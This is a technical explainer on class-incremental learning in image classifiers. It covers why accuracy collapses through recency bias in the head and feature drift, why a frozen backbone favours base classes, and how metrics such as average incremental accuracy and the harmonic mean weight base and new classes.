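# Catastrophic forgetting and bias toward base classes in class-incremental learning, and what end-to-end training can do about them

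## How class-incremental learning works and what its accuracy curve shows

In class-incremental learning, an image classifier learns new classes in successive steps and must choose among every class it has been trained on so far. At each step, most or all of the earlier training images are no longer available. If a neural network trains only on the new classes, its accuracy on the old ones usually collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Many companies avoid this by keeping all the data and retraining from scratch each time, but retraining takes a lot of computation, a robot may not have room for all the data, and privacy law may stop a hospital from keeping its patients' images.

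McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed that learning a new task can damage a network's performance on old ones more than early researchers expected. In one of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, a network that had learned to add one to a digit lost those answers after a single round of training on adding two. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). But a network that resists all change can't learn anything new. This tension between keeping old knowledge and learning is called the stability-plasticity dilemma (Grossberg, 1982).

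### The task and the network

CIFAR-100 is the usual benchmark. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. Researchers commonly divide the classes into steps in one of two ways. In the first split, the network learns 50 classes and then learns the other 50 in ten steps of 5. In the second, it learns all 100 in ten steps of 10. The classes in the first step are the base classes, so the first split has 50 and the second has 10. Both splits end with the same 100 classes and test images.

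*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name "class-incremental learning" and set three conditions for it. The learner must handle classes that arrive at different times, provide a usable classifier for all classes seen so far at any moment, and keep its memory and computation bounded or growing very slowly. The third condition rules out the trivial solution of storing everything.

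The network itself has two parts. The backbone turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of numbers that describes the image. The head holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ per class, and computes a score for each class, $z_k = w_k^\top f(x) + b_k$. When 5 new classes arrive, the head gains 5 weight vectors and the backbone keeps its shape. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

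$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. If the third is correct, the loss is 2.41, and training changes the weights much more. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the network can only become more confident in one class by becoming less confident in others.

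Class-incremental learning is harder than task-incremental learning because the network must classify a test image without being given the step it came from. Suppose the network learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses. In task-incremental learning, it is given the step, so for an image of a cow it only has to choose between cow and horse. In class-incremental learning, it must also distinguish cows from cats, although it never trained on the two together.

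Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran the same methods both ways on CIFAR-100 in ten steps of 10. A network without any protection against forgetting finished at 61.43 percent when told the step and at 7.71 percent when not told. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier steps, scored 76.34 percent in the first case and 8.24 in the second. So a method can look nearly solved on the easier problem and be close to useless on the harder one. (The absolute numbers depend on the set-up. These networks had convolutional layers that the researchers had trained on a related dataset, CIFAR-10, and then frozen.)

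### Reference points and stored examples

Most results fall between two reference methods. Joint training uses the data of all classes together, and researchers usually treat its accuracy as the ceiling. In the same experiment by van de Ven and colleagues, it reached 49.78 percent when the network had to choose among all 100 classes. Rebuffi and colleagues got 68.6 percent with a deeper network. The ceiling therefore depends on the architecture and has to be measured on the same network as the method under test. The lower reference is plain fine-tuning, which continues training the network on each new batch of classes without protecting what it learned about the old ones.

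Many methods sit between these two because they keep exemplars, a small set of old training images to mix with the new ones. A common budget for CIFAR-100 is 2,000 images in total, or 4 percent of the training set. In the split with 50 base classes, that leaves 40 images per base class when the first new classes arrive with 500 images each. After all 100 classes have been introduced, the budget allows only 20 per class. Other methods store no images but may keep a prototype of each class, which is a summary in feature space such as the class's average feature vector.

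### Where the sequence starts

The split with 50 base classes is a warm start, which *EFC++* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2025) defines as a sequence whose first step holds 40 or 50 percent of all classes. Training from random weights in ten equal steps is a cold start, because the backbone has seen only 10 classes before new ones arrive. On the same 100 classes, the EFC++ method, which stores no old images, ended with 62.15 percent accuracy from the warm start and 47.52 percent from the cold start.

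Some models start from weights already trained on a separate, usually much larger, dataset. This pretraining puts their scores in a different range than training from scratch does. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) reports 83.70 percent accuracy at the end of a CIFAR-100 sequence, using a deliberately simple method on top of pretrained features.

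The initial weights can also change which method wins, so a ranking of methods means little unless one knows what weights they started from. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) found that a simple penalty on changing the weights did poorly from random weights but beat more sophisticated methods from pretrained ones. *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (2022) found something similar for iCaRL when each training image passes through the network only once. iCaRL was mediocre when trained from scratch, but it matched or beat a stronger method when both started from ImageNet weights.

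Papers differ in what they call a "warm start". Jučas and Pan (2026), in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*, use the term for both a large first step and outside pretraining. Their definition of cold start excludes both, in agreement with Magistri and colleagues. It is safer to treat the two separately, because training a backbone on 50 CIFAR classes helps far less than training it on a million other photographs.

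In the few-shot variant of the task, each base class typically has hundreds of images, but each later class has only about five. The later steps contain so little data that overfitting becomes a problem as well as forgetting.

### Two uses of "end-to-end"

*End-to-End Incremental Learning* (Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) uses "end-to-end" to mean "learning the data representation and the classifier jointly". One loss updates the backbone and the head together at every step. The paper contrasts this with iCaRL, which also keeps training its backbone but ignores the head at test time and instead assigns an image to the class whose exemplars have the nearest average feature vector.

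People also use "end-to-end" more loosely, for a network that learns everything from random weights, without pretraining. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead call this property "tabula rasa". They required it of every method in their survey so that classes seen in pretraining could not bias the comparison.

A method can have either property without the other. Castro and colleagues note that their procedure also works on a pretrained model, which would combine joint updates with outside data. Jučas and Pan use no outside data, but their method is not end-to-end in Castro and colleagues' sense, because the backbone has fixed random weights and only the head learns. Joint updating is the more useful meaning of "end-to-end", because "from scratch" already describes training without outside data.

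### Four measures

Write $a_{t,i}$ for the accuracy on the classes of step $i$, measured after training step $t$, with all classes seen so far as possible answers. Let $n_i$ be the number of classes in step $i$ and $T$ the number of steps, counting the base step as the first. The accuracy after step $t$ weights each group by its size:

$$A_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i\, a_{t,i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i}$$

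Final accuracy is the last of these values, $A_T$. Average incremental accuracy is their mean over the whole sequence:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t$$

Forgetting compares the best past accuracy on a step with the present one, and averages over all steps except the last:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i \le t < T} a_{t,i} - a_{T,i}\Big)$$

Here is a three-step sequence with invented accuracies, in percent, for 20 base classes and two later steps of 10:

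| Measured after | Base classes (20) | Step 2 classes (10) | Step 3 classes (10) | All classes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80 | – | – | 80.0 |
| Step 2 | 60 | 90 | – | 70.0 |
| Step 3 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 57.5 |

The last entry is $(20 \cdot 50 + 10 \cdot 40 + 10 \cdot 90)/40 = 57.5$, which is the final accuracy. The average incremental accuracy is $(80 + 70 + 57.5)/3$, or about 69.2. Accuracy fell from 80 to 50 on the base classes and from 90 to 40 on the step 2 classes, so forgetting is $(30 + 50)/2 = 40$ points.

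Rebuffi and colleagues, who introduced the average, include the first step in it. Castro and colleagues leave that step out because no incremental learning has happened yet. In the invented example, leaving it out would lower the average from 69.2 to 63.8. This choice doesn't affect final accuracy.

*EndoCIL* (2025) reports results on endoscopy images. On the Hyper-Kvasir dataset, joint training reached 88.11 percent accuracy. Plain fine-tuning had a final accuracy of 35.38 percent, an average of 53.33 percent and forgetting of 43.22 points. The average is much higher than the final accuracy because it includes the early steps, when there were few classes to confuse. Less forgetting doesn't always mean higher final accuracy. On the Gastrovision dataset, iCaRL forgot more than fine-tuning (40.77 points against 29.27) but still had a much higher final accuracy (56.36 percent against 30.19).

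Small accuracy gaps between papers also deserve some suspicion, because the same method can score differently in each. Magistri and colleagues report the 47.52 percent above for their method on ten steps of 10 classes. Jučas and Pan, who tuned every method separately for each number of steps, got a final accuracy of 52.68 percent with the same method on that split.

### The early drop and the slow decline

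The accuracy curve plots $A_t$ against the number of steps. Masana and colleagues measured it for fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes each, with and without exemplars. The last column of the table below gives the calculated accuracy of a network that gets every image from the newest ten classes right and all others wrong.

| After step | Classes seen | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with 2,000 exemplars | Newest ten classes only |
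|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 27.9 | 61.7 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 90 | 9.0 | 38.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 |

Plain fine-tuning loses 53 points of accuracy over the first two new steps (the early drop) and 20 more over the remaining seven (the slow decline). In a simple reference method like this one, the early drop is also called "baseline collapse". With exemplars, the early drop shrinks to 19 points and the slow decline is 24 points.

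With plain fine-tuning, the network probably had almost nothing left to forget by step 3, and its curve kept falling slowly because ten classes are a smaller and smaller share of the total. Its score is 84 percent of the figure in the last column after step 3 and 79 percent after step 10, close to the 80.7 percent it scored on its base classes. This is what one would expect from a network that learns each new batch about as well as the first and retains nothing from earlier batches. Consistent with this, Rebuffi and colleagues found that after ten batches, a fine-tuned network gave every test image a label from the last batch. With 50 base classes, the drop would be even more abrupt, because a network that knew only its newest 5 classes could score at most 9.1 percent after the first new step.

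With exemplars, the decline in accuracy is harder to interpret because some old knowledge survives and can still be lost gradually. Accuracy would also fall somewhat without any forgetting, since choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among 10, even for a network that has all the data. To account for this, Masana and colleagues run joint training at every step, which gives a ceiling for comparison at each point on the curve.

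An accuracy curve can also decline gently when the network fails to learn new classes. Rebuffi and colleagues tested a network whose backbone they froze after the first batch, and its errors were biased the other way, towards the base classes. In an extreme case, a network would keep 80 percent accuracy on 50 base classes and never get a new class right. Its overall accuracy would fall from 80 to 72.7 percent at the first new step and then gradually to 40 percent by the end, with no sharp drop.

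## Why accuracy collapses when new classes arrive

Plain fine-tuning biases the head toward the new classes. It also changes the backbone, so images of old classes no longer produce the features that the head's old weights fit.

### How the head turns against old classes

Take one training image with features $f$ and correct class $y$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is

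$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Each score is $w_k^\top f + b_k$, so the derivative with respect to the weight vector $w_k$ is the same number multiplied by $f$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore makes these changes:

$$\Delta w_k = -\eta\, p_k f \quad (k \neq y), \qquad \Delta w_y = +\eta\,(1 - p_y) f$$

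In plain fine-tuning, every training image belongs to a new class. Training on an image lowers the weights of all the old classes along $f$ and raises only the weights of the image's own class, so no image raises the weights of an old class.

Suppose an image of a new class starts with scores of 2 and 1 for two old classes and 0 for its own. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set $\eta |f|^2 = 1$ and ignore the offsets. Each update then lowers each old class's score by the probability the model assigns to that class.

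| | Old class A | Old class B | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After one update | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| After two updates | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.61 |

After only two updates, the new class has the highest score. Class A's score falls more than class B's because the network gave A a higher probability, so the old class most similar to the new image, as measured by the network's predictions, falls the most.

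This is the right result for the new image, but the same weights also score old images. For an old image with features $g$, the update changes the score of old class $k$ by $-\eta\, p_k f^\top g$ and the new class's score by $+\eta\,(1 - p_y) f^\top g$. Both changes are proportional to $f^\top g$, the overlap between the two feature vectors. If the overlap is zero, the old image's scores don't change.

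Suppose an image of class A also started with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If its overlap with $f$ is half of $|f|^2$, the two updates leave it with 1.44 for class A and 0.81 for the new class, so the network still labels it correctly. If the overlap is above about 0.73 of $|f|^2$, the network labels it as the new class. Real training makes far more than two updates, and in a standard ResNet the features that reach the head are never negative, so almost any two images overlap somewhat. Each update also lowers an old class's offset by $\eta\, p_k$, which reduces that class's score on every image regardless of overlap.

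In *SS-IL*, Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020) argued that this gradient is the root cause of recency bias, the tendency to label images as one of the newest classes. They trained a network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes in ten steps of 100, with 10,000 exemplars. After the last step, the network assigned most images of old classes to the newest 100.

Their network had exemplars, so replay doesn't remove the problem. Replay lets only a few images raise the old classes' weights. In the CIFAR-100 split with 50 base classes and 2,000 exemplars, the first new step mixes 40 images of each base class with 500 of each new class, for a total of 4,500. In one pass through this data, 40 images raise a given base class's weights and 4,460 lower them. For a new class, 500 raise them and 4,000 lower them. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) describes this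 as old classes receiving more penalties than rewards, and reports much larger average head weights for new classes than for old ones.

Data imbalance alone favors the new classes. With 500 training images per new class and 40 per old class, a model whose features carried no information would minimize its loss by scoring each new class about 2.5 higher than each old class, because $\ln(500/40) \approx 2.5$. The features of an old-class image have to make up that difference for the image to be classified correctly. Old-class scores may partly recover from their fall at the start of a step as training on the exemplars continues, but the bias remains as long as the data is unbalanced.

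A comparison without exemplars by Masana and colleagues supports this account of the head. They fine-tuned with the softmax computed either over all classes so far or over only the current step's classes, and the second version forgot significantly less. Restricting the softmax gives the old classes' weights no gradient, so the loss doesn't push them down. However, it doesn't make the new classes' scores comparable with the old ones, and the backbone still changes.

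### How the features move

The loss also has a derivative with respect to the features themselves:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y$$

Gradient descent moves against this derivative, so it pushes the features of an image from a new class towards that class's weight vector and away from a probability-weighted average of all the weight vectors, most of which belong to old classes at first. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives a similar term for networks with one shared head and concludes that training on new classes pushes features away from the old classes' weights.

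Training can only move the features of new images by changing the backbone's weights, which old images also pass through. As in the head, if training changes a layer's weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the layer's output for an old input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$, which is zero only if every row of $\Delta W$ is orthogonal to $x$. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) therefore restricts each update to directions that old inputs barely use. On CIFAR-100, tightening this restriction reduced interference in every layer and improved accuracy.

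This movement of old classes in feature space is called feature drift. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) calls it "projection drift" and distinguishes it from damage within the output layer. After drift, the features of an image from an old class no longer match that class's head weights or stored prototype, even if neither has changed.

Drift doesn't necessarily destroy information. If the features of a class's images all moved together and stayed apart from other classes, a new head could recognise them as well as before. Some methods rely on this when they estimate the movement and shift the stored prototypes to match. But if drift mixes two classes together, no linear head can separate them again.

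### Confusion between classes that never trained together

A network could keep everything it learned and still confuse classes from different steps. If the first step contains lemons and tomatoes, and the second contains bananas and strawberries, colour is enough to solve each step. But lemons and bananas are both yellow, so telling them apart requires shape, which the network did not have to learn in either step.

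Masana and colleagues call this inter-task confusion and note that it affects every layer of the network. It differs from forgetting because the network never had the knowledge in the first place. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) treats the benefit of seeing classes together as a third factor, alongside forgetting and the ability to learn. To isolate this benefit, the paper uses an ensemble of networks built to retain earlier knowledge perfectly.

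*Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (Khademi Nori and Kim, 2024) proves that discriminative models, which learn to tell classes apart, can't reach the best possible accuracy in class-incremental learning because of task confusion. Generative models can, because they learn what each class looks like without comparing it to others. The theorem concerns the optimum, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy an ordinary classifier loses in practice. Exemplars should reduce the confusion because they put old and new classes in the same training batch, but 20 or 40 images show only a small part of a class.

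### Where the loss sits

All of these problems lower the same accuracy figure, so we can't tell them apart from the accuracy curve alone. To estimate how much of the drop comes from the head, researchers can freeze the backbone after incremental training, retrain only the head on the full data of all classes, and measure how much accuracy recovers. This is useful only as a diagnosis, because a real learner no longer has the old images.

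Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, ran this test on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes. They trained their network with 2,000 exemplars and distillation, an extra loss that trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs on old classes. Their result therefore applies to replay rather than plain fine-tuning.

| Classes seen | Incremental training (%) | After retraining the head on all data (%) | Gain (points) |
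|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.05 | 84.39 | – |
| 40 | 72.22 | 76.15 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 59.41 | 69.51 | 10.1 |
| 80 | 50.43 | 64.03 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 40.34 | 60.93 | 20.6 |

At the end, the backbone's features could support almost 61 percent accuracy, but the head reached only 40 percent. The old classes were much easier to recover from the features than the network's predictions suggested.

The gain was small at the first new step and grew with later steps. This fits the imbalance in the head's updates, because the 2,000 exemplars gave each old class 100 images when the second batch arrived but only 25 when the last one did, while each new class always had 500. So with replay, at least in this experiment, the head accounts for more of the later decline than of the first fall.

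Retraining on all data removes the imbalance, fits the head to the drifted features, and lets the head compare classes that were never trained together on their full data. But recency bias probably accounted for the largest part of the 20.6 points, because Wu and colleagues recovered 16.4 of them by correcting only the scale and offset of the new classes' scores.

The retrained head still fell short of joint training, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the features. They plot this gap but don't give numbers for it. If joint training here also reaches the 68.6 percent that Rebuffi and colleagues got with the same type of network, the head accounts for roughly 21 points of the total loss of about 28, and the backbone for roughly 8.

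Mittal, Galesso and Brox (2021), in *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning*, directly measured how much of the accuracy loss comes from the backbone and got a similar number. They used 50 base classes, five steps of 10 classes and 2,000 exemplars. Even with the head retrained on all the data, their network scored 9.7 points below one trained on all classes together, so fixing the head alone would not close the gap.

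Without replay, the features can also retain much more information about old classes than the predictions show. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8 percent to zero. Retraining only the head restored it to 41.5 percent, about three quarters of the original level. Heads trained on individual earlier layers recovered even more, so the damage was greater near the output. Still, the final features didn't support recovery of the remaining quarter, which is a substantial loss in the backbone.

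*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) explains why preserving a network's features takes fewer exemplars than preserving its classification head. A few images per class are enough to keep the classes separable in feature space. But many different heads can classify those few images correctly, and most of them put the boundaries in the wrong place for the thousands of images no longer available for training.

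Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) attribute even less of the forgetting to the backbone in their study of sound recordings, *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*. They trained a network on 30 classes of sounds and then in four steps of 5 new classes each, using two datasets, AudioSet and FSD50K. Freezing the whole backbone after the first step worked best, with 0.1 to 0.2 points of forgetting, compared with 1.1 to 4.0 for distillation and 3.8 to 13.8 for methods that protected only selected parts of the backbone. They concluded that forgetting happens mainly in the head and that the learned features remain useful for later classes.

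Their experiments don't establish the first half of that conclusion. They never retrained a head on the changed features, which would show where the forgetting occurs. Their loss function also covered only the current step's classes and scored each class separately, without a softmax. With a frozen backbone, new training then leaves the old classes' scores almost unchanged, so very little could cause forgetting. The much larger forgetting in networks whose backbones kept changing could just as well mean that the backbone was the problem.

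The distillation result is better evidence for their view, since that network forgot fairly little even though its backbone was not frozen. The claim that the features remain useful is also plausible in this setting, because the first step included 30 of the 50 classes and the rest came from the same dataset. Casciotti and Mesaros limit their conclusion to tasks with the same data distribution.

### The opposite failure with a frozen backbone

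Freezing the backbone after training on the base classes stops feature drift. If the old classes' head weights also stay fixed, training on new classes can't reduce them. But Rebuffi and colleagues found that the model then errs towards the base classes instead of the new ones.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Mitigating Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, explain this with neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When a classifier trains for long enough, the features of all images in a class contract towards a single point. The points of the different classes spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With $K$ classes, the cosine similarity between any two class points, measured from their common centre, is

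$$\cos(\mu_i, \mu_j) = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For 60 base classes, this is about −0.017, so the points lie almost at right angles to one another.

This arrangement is ideal for the base classes, but it leaves no room for new ones. The backbone has learned to map every image to one of 60 regions of feature space, and it tends to do the same with images of classes it wasn't trained on.

Suppose the backbone maps the images of a new class in equal numbers onto three base-class points. The new class's prototype is the average of the three, so each image has a cosine similarity of only about 0.57 with it, but a similarity of 1 with the base class whose point it landed on. A classifier that picks the most similar prototype will choose that base class every time, even though the new class's prototype is exactly right. More images of the new class wouldn't help, because the backbone would still map them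 to the same three points.

Real networks reach this state only partly, which is why a frozen backbone can still recognise some new classes. Zhao and colleagues trained a backbone on only the base classes of miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and plotted the features of test images in two dimensions. Images of 15 new classes were scattered over the positions of the base classes. When they changed the loss to separate the base classes more clearly, the new images fell even closer to the base-class positions, as the neural-collapse account would predict.

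The evidence comes from two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which can distort distances. The experiment also uses the few-shot variant, but that matters less here than it might seem, because the plots show how the backbone represents test images after full training on the base classes. Having few training examples for the new classes affects their prototypes, which lowers the final accuracy further.

Mittal and colleagues found related effects with ordinary amounts of data and a backbone that kept training. CIFAR-100's classes form 20 broader groups, and they checked how often a network's scores indicated the right group after they removed its top score. This measures how much the network represents about which classes resemble each other, information that disappears if all classes are equally far apart. When they trained on the base classes for 500 passes through the data instead of 100, this measure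 fell from 38.7 to 28.0 percent. The later loss of accuracy on base classes rose from 16.0 to 18.6 points, and the backbone's gap to joint training widened from 9.0 to 10.0 points.

Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others, had a stronger effect. It tends to draw images towards their class centre and make the centres equidistant. In a separate comparison by Mittal and colleagues, label smoothing widened the backbone's gap from 9.7 to 12.8 points, while heavy data augmentation narrowed it to 6.7. So part of the damage depends on how the network learned the base classes before any new class arrived.

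In *Alleviating Regional Shortcuts for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of an image lead to these errors, using miniImageNet with 60 base classes and 40 new ones, again with a frozen backbone. In one example, an ant-like insect sits on a corn cob. "Ant" was a base class and "corn" was a new one. The network responded to the insect but hardly at all to the corn, and it labelled the image as an ant.

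They argue that training on the base classes rewards a network for relying on the few image regions that best separate those classes. Since these regions are enough to classify base images correctly, training does little to make the network learn other features. Features that only separate the base classes can't do much for other classes. When the network later sees corn, for example, it has no strong response to corn-like patterns that a new head could use.

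Zhou and colleagues also report that most wrong predictions on new-class images went to base classes. Chance explains some of this. Once all 100 classes are present, 60 of the 99 possible wrong labels for a new-class image are base classes, so about 61 percent of errors would go to base classes even if errors were spread evenly. The analysis of image regions is better evidence of a bias than this majority alone.

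According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that train the backbone on the few new images improve accuracy on the newest classes but reduce it on classes added in earlier steps. Recency bias and feature drift return, and the base classes still have an advantage.

### Why replay protects some old classes better than others

Average forgetting hides large differences between classes. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) gave every old class the same number of exemplars and still found that some classes lost far more accuracy than others. They measured forgetting as the fraction of a class's original accuracy that was lost, so a class that fell from 80 to 40 percent scored 0.5.

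In 1,200 training steps sampled from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the average gap between the most and least forgotten class was between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the dataset and step. The steps varied in the order of the classes, the number of classes per step, and the share of images kept, which was 8, 20 or 40 percent. The more forgotten half of the classes lost 0.25 to 0.28 more on average than the other half, so the gap wasn't due only to extreme cases. In 12 percent of the steps, the least forgotten class improved slightly.

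An old class's initial similarity to the new classes partly predicts how much it will be forgotten, but leaves out much of what happens during training. The derivation for the head suggests that the old classes most similar to the new ones should lose the most. An earlier study had proposed this and measured similarity by the average score the model gave each old class on new images before training on them. Tamajo and colleagues found that this measure correlated moderately with forgetting at the second step, but by the third step on Tiny ImageNet the correlation was only 0.25.

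They therefore measured interference throughout each step. For an old class $c$, let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on all of its original training images. Following this gradient downhill would preserve the class. Any other contribution $v$ to the update gradient interferes to the extent that it points the opposite way:

$$\text{interference}_c(v) = -\frac{v^\top g_c}{|g_c|}$$

They computed this in the last layer for three contributions: the push of the new classes on the old class's own head weights (the effect worked out above), the mismatch between the gradient from the class's few exemplars and the gradient from its full data, and the same mismatch in all the other old classes. The table shows how well each contribution predicted the ranking of classes by forgetting, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

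| Source of interference | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in the class's own exemplars | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Push from the new classes | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Mismatch in other classes' exemplars | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three combined | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

The best single predictor was how poorly a class's exemplars represented its full data. This mismatch can change even when the exemplars stay the same. Tamajo and colleagues repeated some steps with different new classes, keeping the exemplars, starting weights and random seed fixed. An old class's exemplars tended to represent it worse in runs where the new classes pushed harder against it. The push from new classes may do much of its harm indirectly, by moving the network to a state in which a few exemplars represent the whole class poorly.

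Apart from the repeated runs, these results are correlations, and Tamajo and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes the forgetting. They studied sequences of at most three steps. They also computed interference only in the last layer, so how much the backbone contributes is still unknown. Still, the gaps are large enough to show that storing an equal number of exemplars per class doesn't protect all classes equally. Storing more images of the vulnerable classes is difficult because a learner has to choose its exemplars before it knows which new classes will come next.

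### Which failure arises under which method

| Failure | Plain fine-tuning | Replay | Frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency bias in the head | Severe | Weaker, but grows as exemplars per class become fewer | None if the old head weights also stay fixed |
| Feature drift | Severe | Weaker | None |
| Confusion between classes from different steps | Severe | Weaker | Remains, because the features fit only the base classes |
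| New images land on base-class positions | Limited, because the backbone adapts to new classes | Limited, for the same reason | Severe |
| Uneven loss among old classes | Hard to see, because nearly all old classes are lost | Large, even with equal exemplars | Limited if the old head weights also stay fixed |

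## How bias toward the base classes is measured

An advantage for the base classes can appear in a network's features, in its predictions, or only in the score that researchers report. Features are biased if the backbone separates the base classes better than the new ones, so even a perfectly trained head would do worse on the new classes. Predictions are biased if the network labels too many images as base classes. A score is biased if its formula gives the base classes more weight than their share of the classes, which can happen even when the network treats all classes alike.

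### How much weight the score gives the base classes

Average incremental accuracy includes the base classes in every term, since they are among the classes seen so far at every step. After step $t$, the base classes have a weight of $n_1/N_t$, where $n_1$ is the number of base classes and $N_t$ is the number of all classes seen so far. Their weight in the average is the mean of this fraction over all $T$ steps:

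$$w_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n_1}{N_t}$$

With 50 base classes and ten steps of 5, $N_t$ grows from 50 to 100 over eleven measurements:

$$w_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{11}\left(\frac{50}{50}+\frac{50}{55}+\frac{50}{60}+\dots+\frac{50}{100}\right) \approx 0.70$$

So the base classes are half of the classes but account for about 70 percent of the score. Leaving the first step out of the average, as Castro and colleagues do, only lowers this to 67 percent.

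Equal steps reduce the total weight of the first classes but don't remove the effect. With ten steps of 10, the first tenth of the classes carries

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 0.29$$

or about 29 percent of the score. Per class, the imbalance is actually larger than in the other split. One class from the first step counts about 29 times as much as one from the last step, compared with about 15 times when there are 50 base classes.

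Giving the base classes more weight is reasonable if people use the classifier throughout the sequence, because they use those classes for longest. But it makes the average a poor measure of how well a method learns new classes. In the split with 50 base classes, raising accuracy on the last five classes by 10 points raises the average by less than 0.05 points. The network in the earlier example, which keeps 80 percent accuracy on the base classes but learns nothing new, ends at 40 percent accuracy, yet its average incremental accuracy is 55.9 percent.

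The few-shot benchmarks usually start with 60 base classes and add 5 new classes in each of eight steps, which gives the base classes 77 percent of the weight in the average accuracy. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning*, calculated the average accuracy of an imaginary "Lazy" network that keeps 85 percent accuracy on the base classes and gets every new-class image wrong. It was 65.49 percent, higher than 11 of the 13 published methods they re-ran on miniImageNet.

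The comparison slightly favors the lazy network, because none of those methods started above 84.2 percent. ALICE, for example, started at 81.1 percent and averaged 64.14 percent. From the same starting point, the lazy network would average 62.5 percent, still less than two points behind ALICE, which does learn new classes.

### Comparing accuracy on base and new classes

Reporting accuracy on base and new classes separately makes this kind of failure visible. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning from an Open-Set Perspective*, the paper that introduced ALICE, give the example of a network with 100 percent accuracy on 60 base classes and 0 percent on 5 new ones. Its overall accuracy is $60/65$, or 92.3 percent, although it has learned nothing new. They propose also reporting the harmonic mean of the accuracy on base classes, $B$, and on new classes, $N$:

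$$H = \frac{2BN}{B+N}$$

In their example, $H$ is zero. *OrCo* (Ahmed, Kukleva and Schiele, 2024) describes a less extreme case on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. A network with 100 percent accuracy on 100 base classes and 10 percent on the first 10 new ones has an overall accuracy of 91.8 percent but a harmonic mean of 18.2 percent.

The harmonic mean can also distinguish two networks with the same overall accuracy. Suppose both have learned 50 base classes and 50 new ones. One has an accuracy of 80 percent on the base classes and 40 percent on the new ones, and the other has 65 and 55 percent. Both average 60 percent, but their harmonic means are 53.3 and 59.6 percent.

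A second measure is the base-to-new accuracy ratio, $B/N$, which is 2.0 for one of these networks and 1.18 for the other. Zhao and colleagues also use a ratio that compares the newest classes with the new classes from earlier steps, because some methods favour only the newest classes.

Tang and colleagues propose a third measure, generalized average accuracy, which lets the reader vary the weight of the base classes. Let $r$ be the number of base classes divided by the number of classes in each later step, and let $a_{t,i}$ again be the accuracy on the classes of step $i$ after training step $t$. Then

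$$G_t(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha r\, a_{t,1} + \sum_{i=2}^{t} a_{t,i}}{\alpha r + (t-1)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the measure is ordinary accuracy over all classes seen so far. With $\alpha = 1/r$, every step counts equally, and with $\alpha = 0$, only the new classes count. To get a single number, Tang and colleagues take the area under the curve from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ and average it over the steps.

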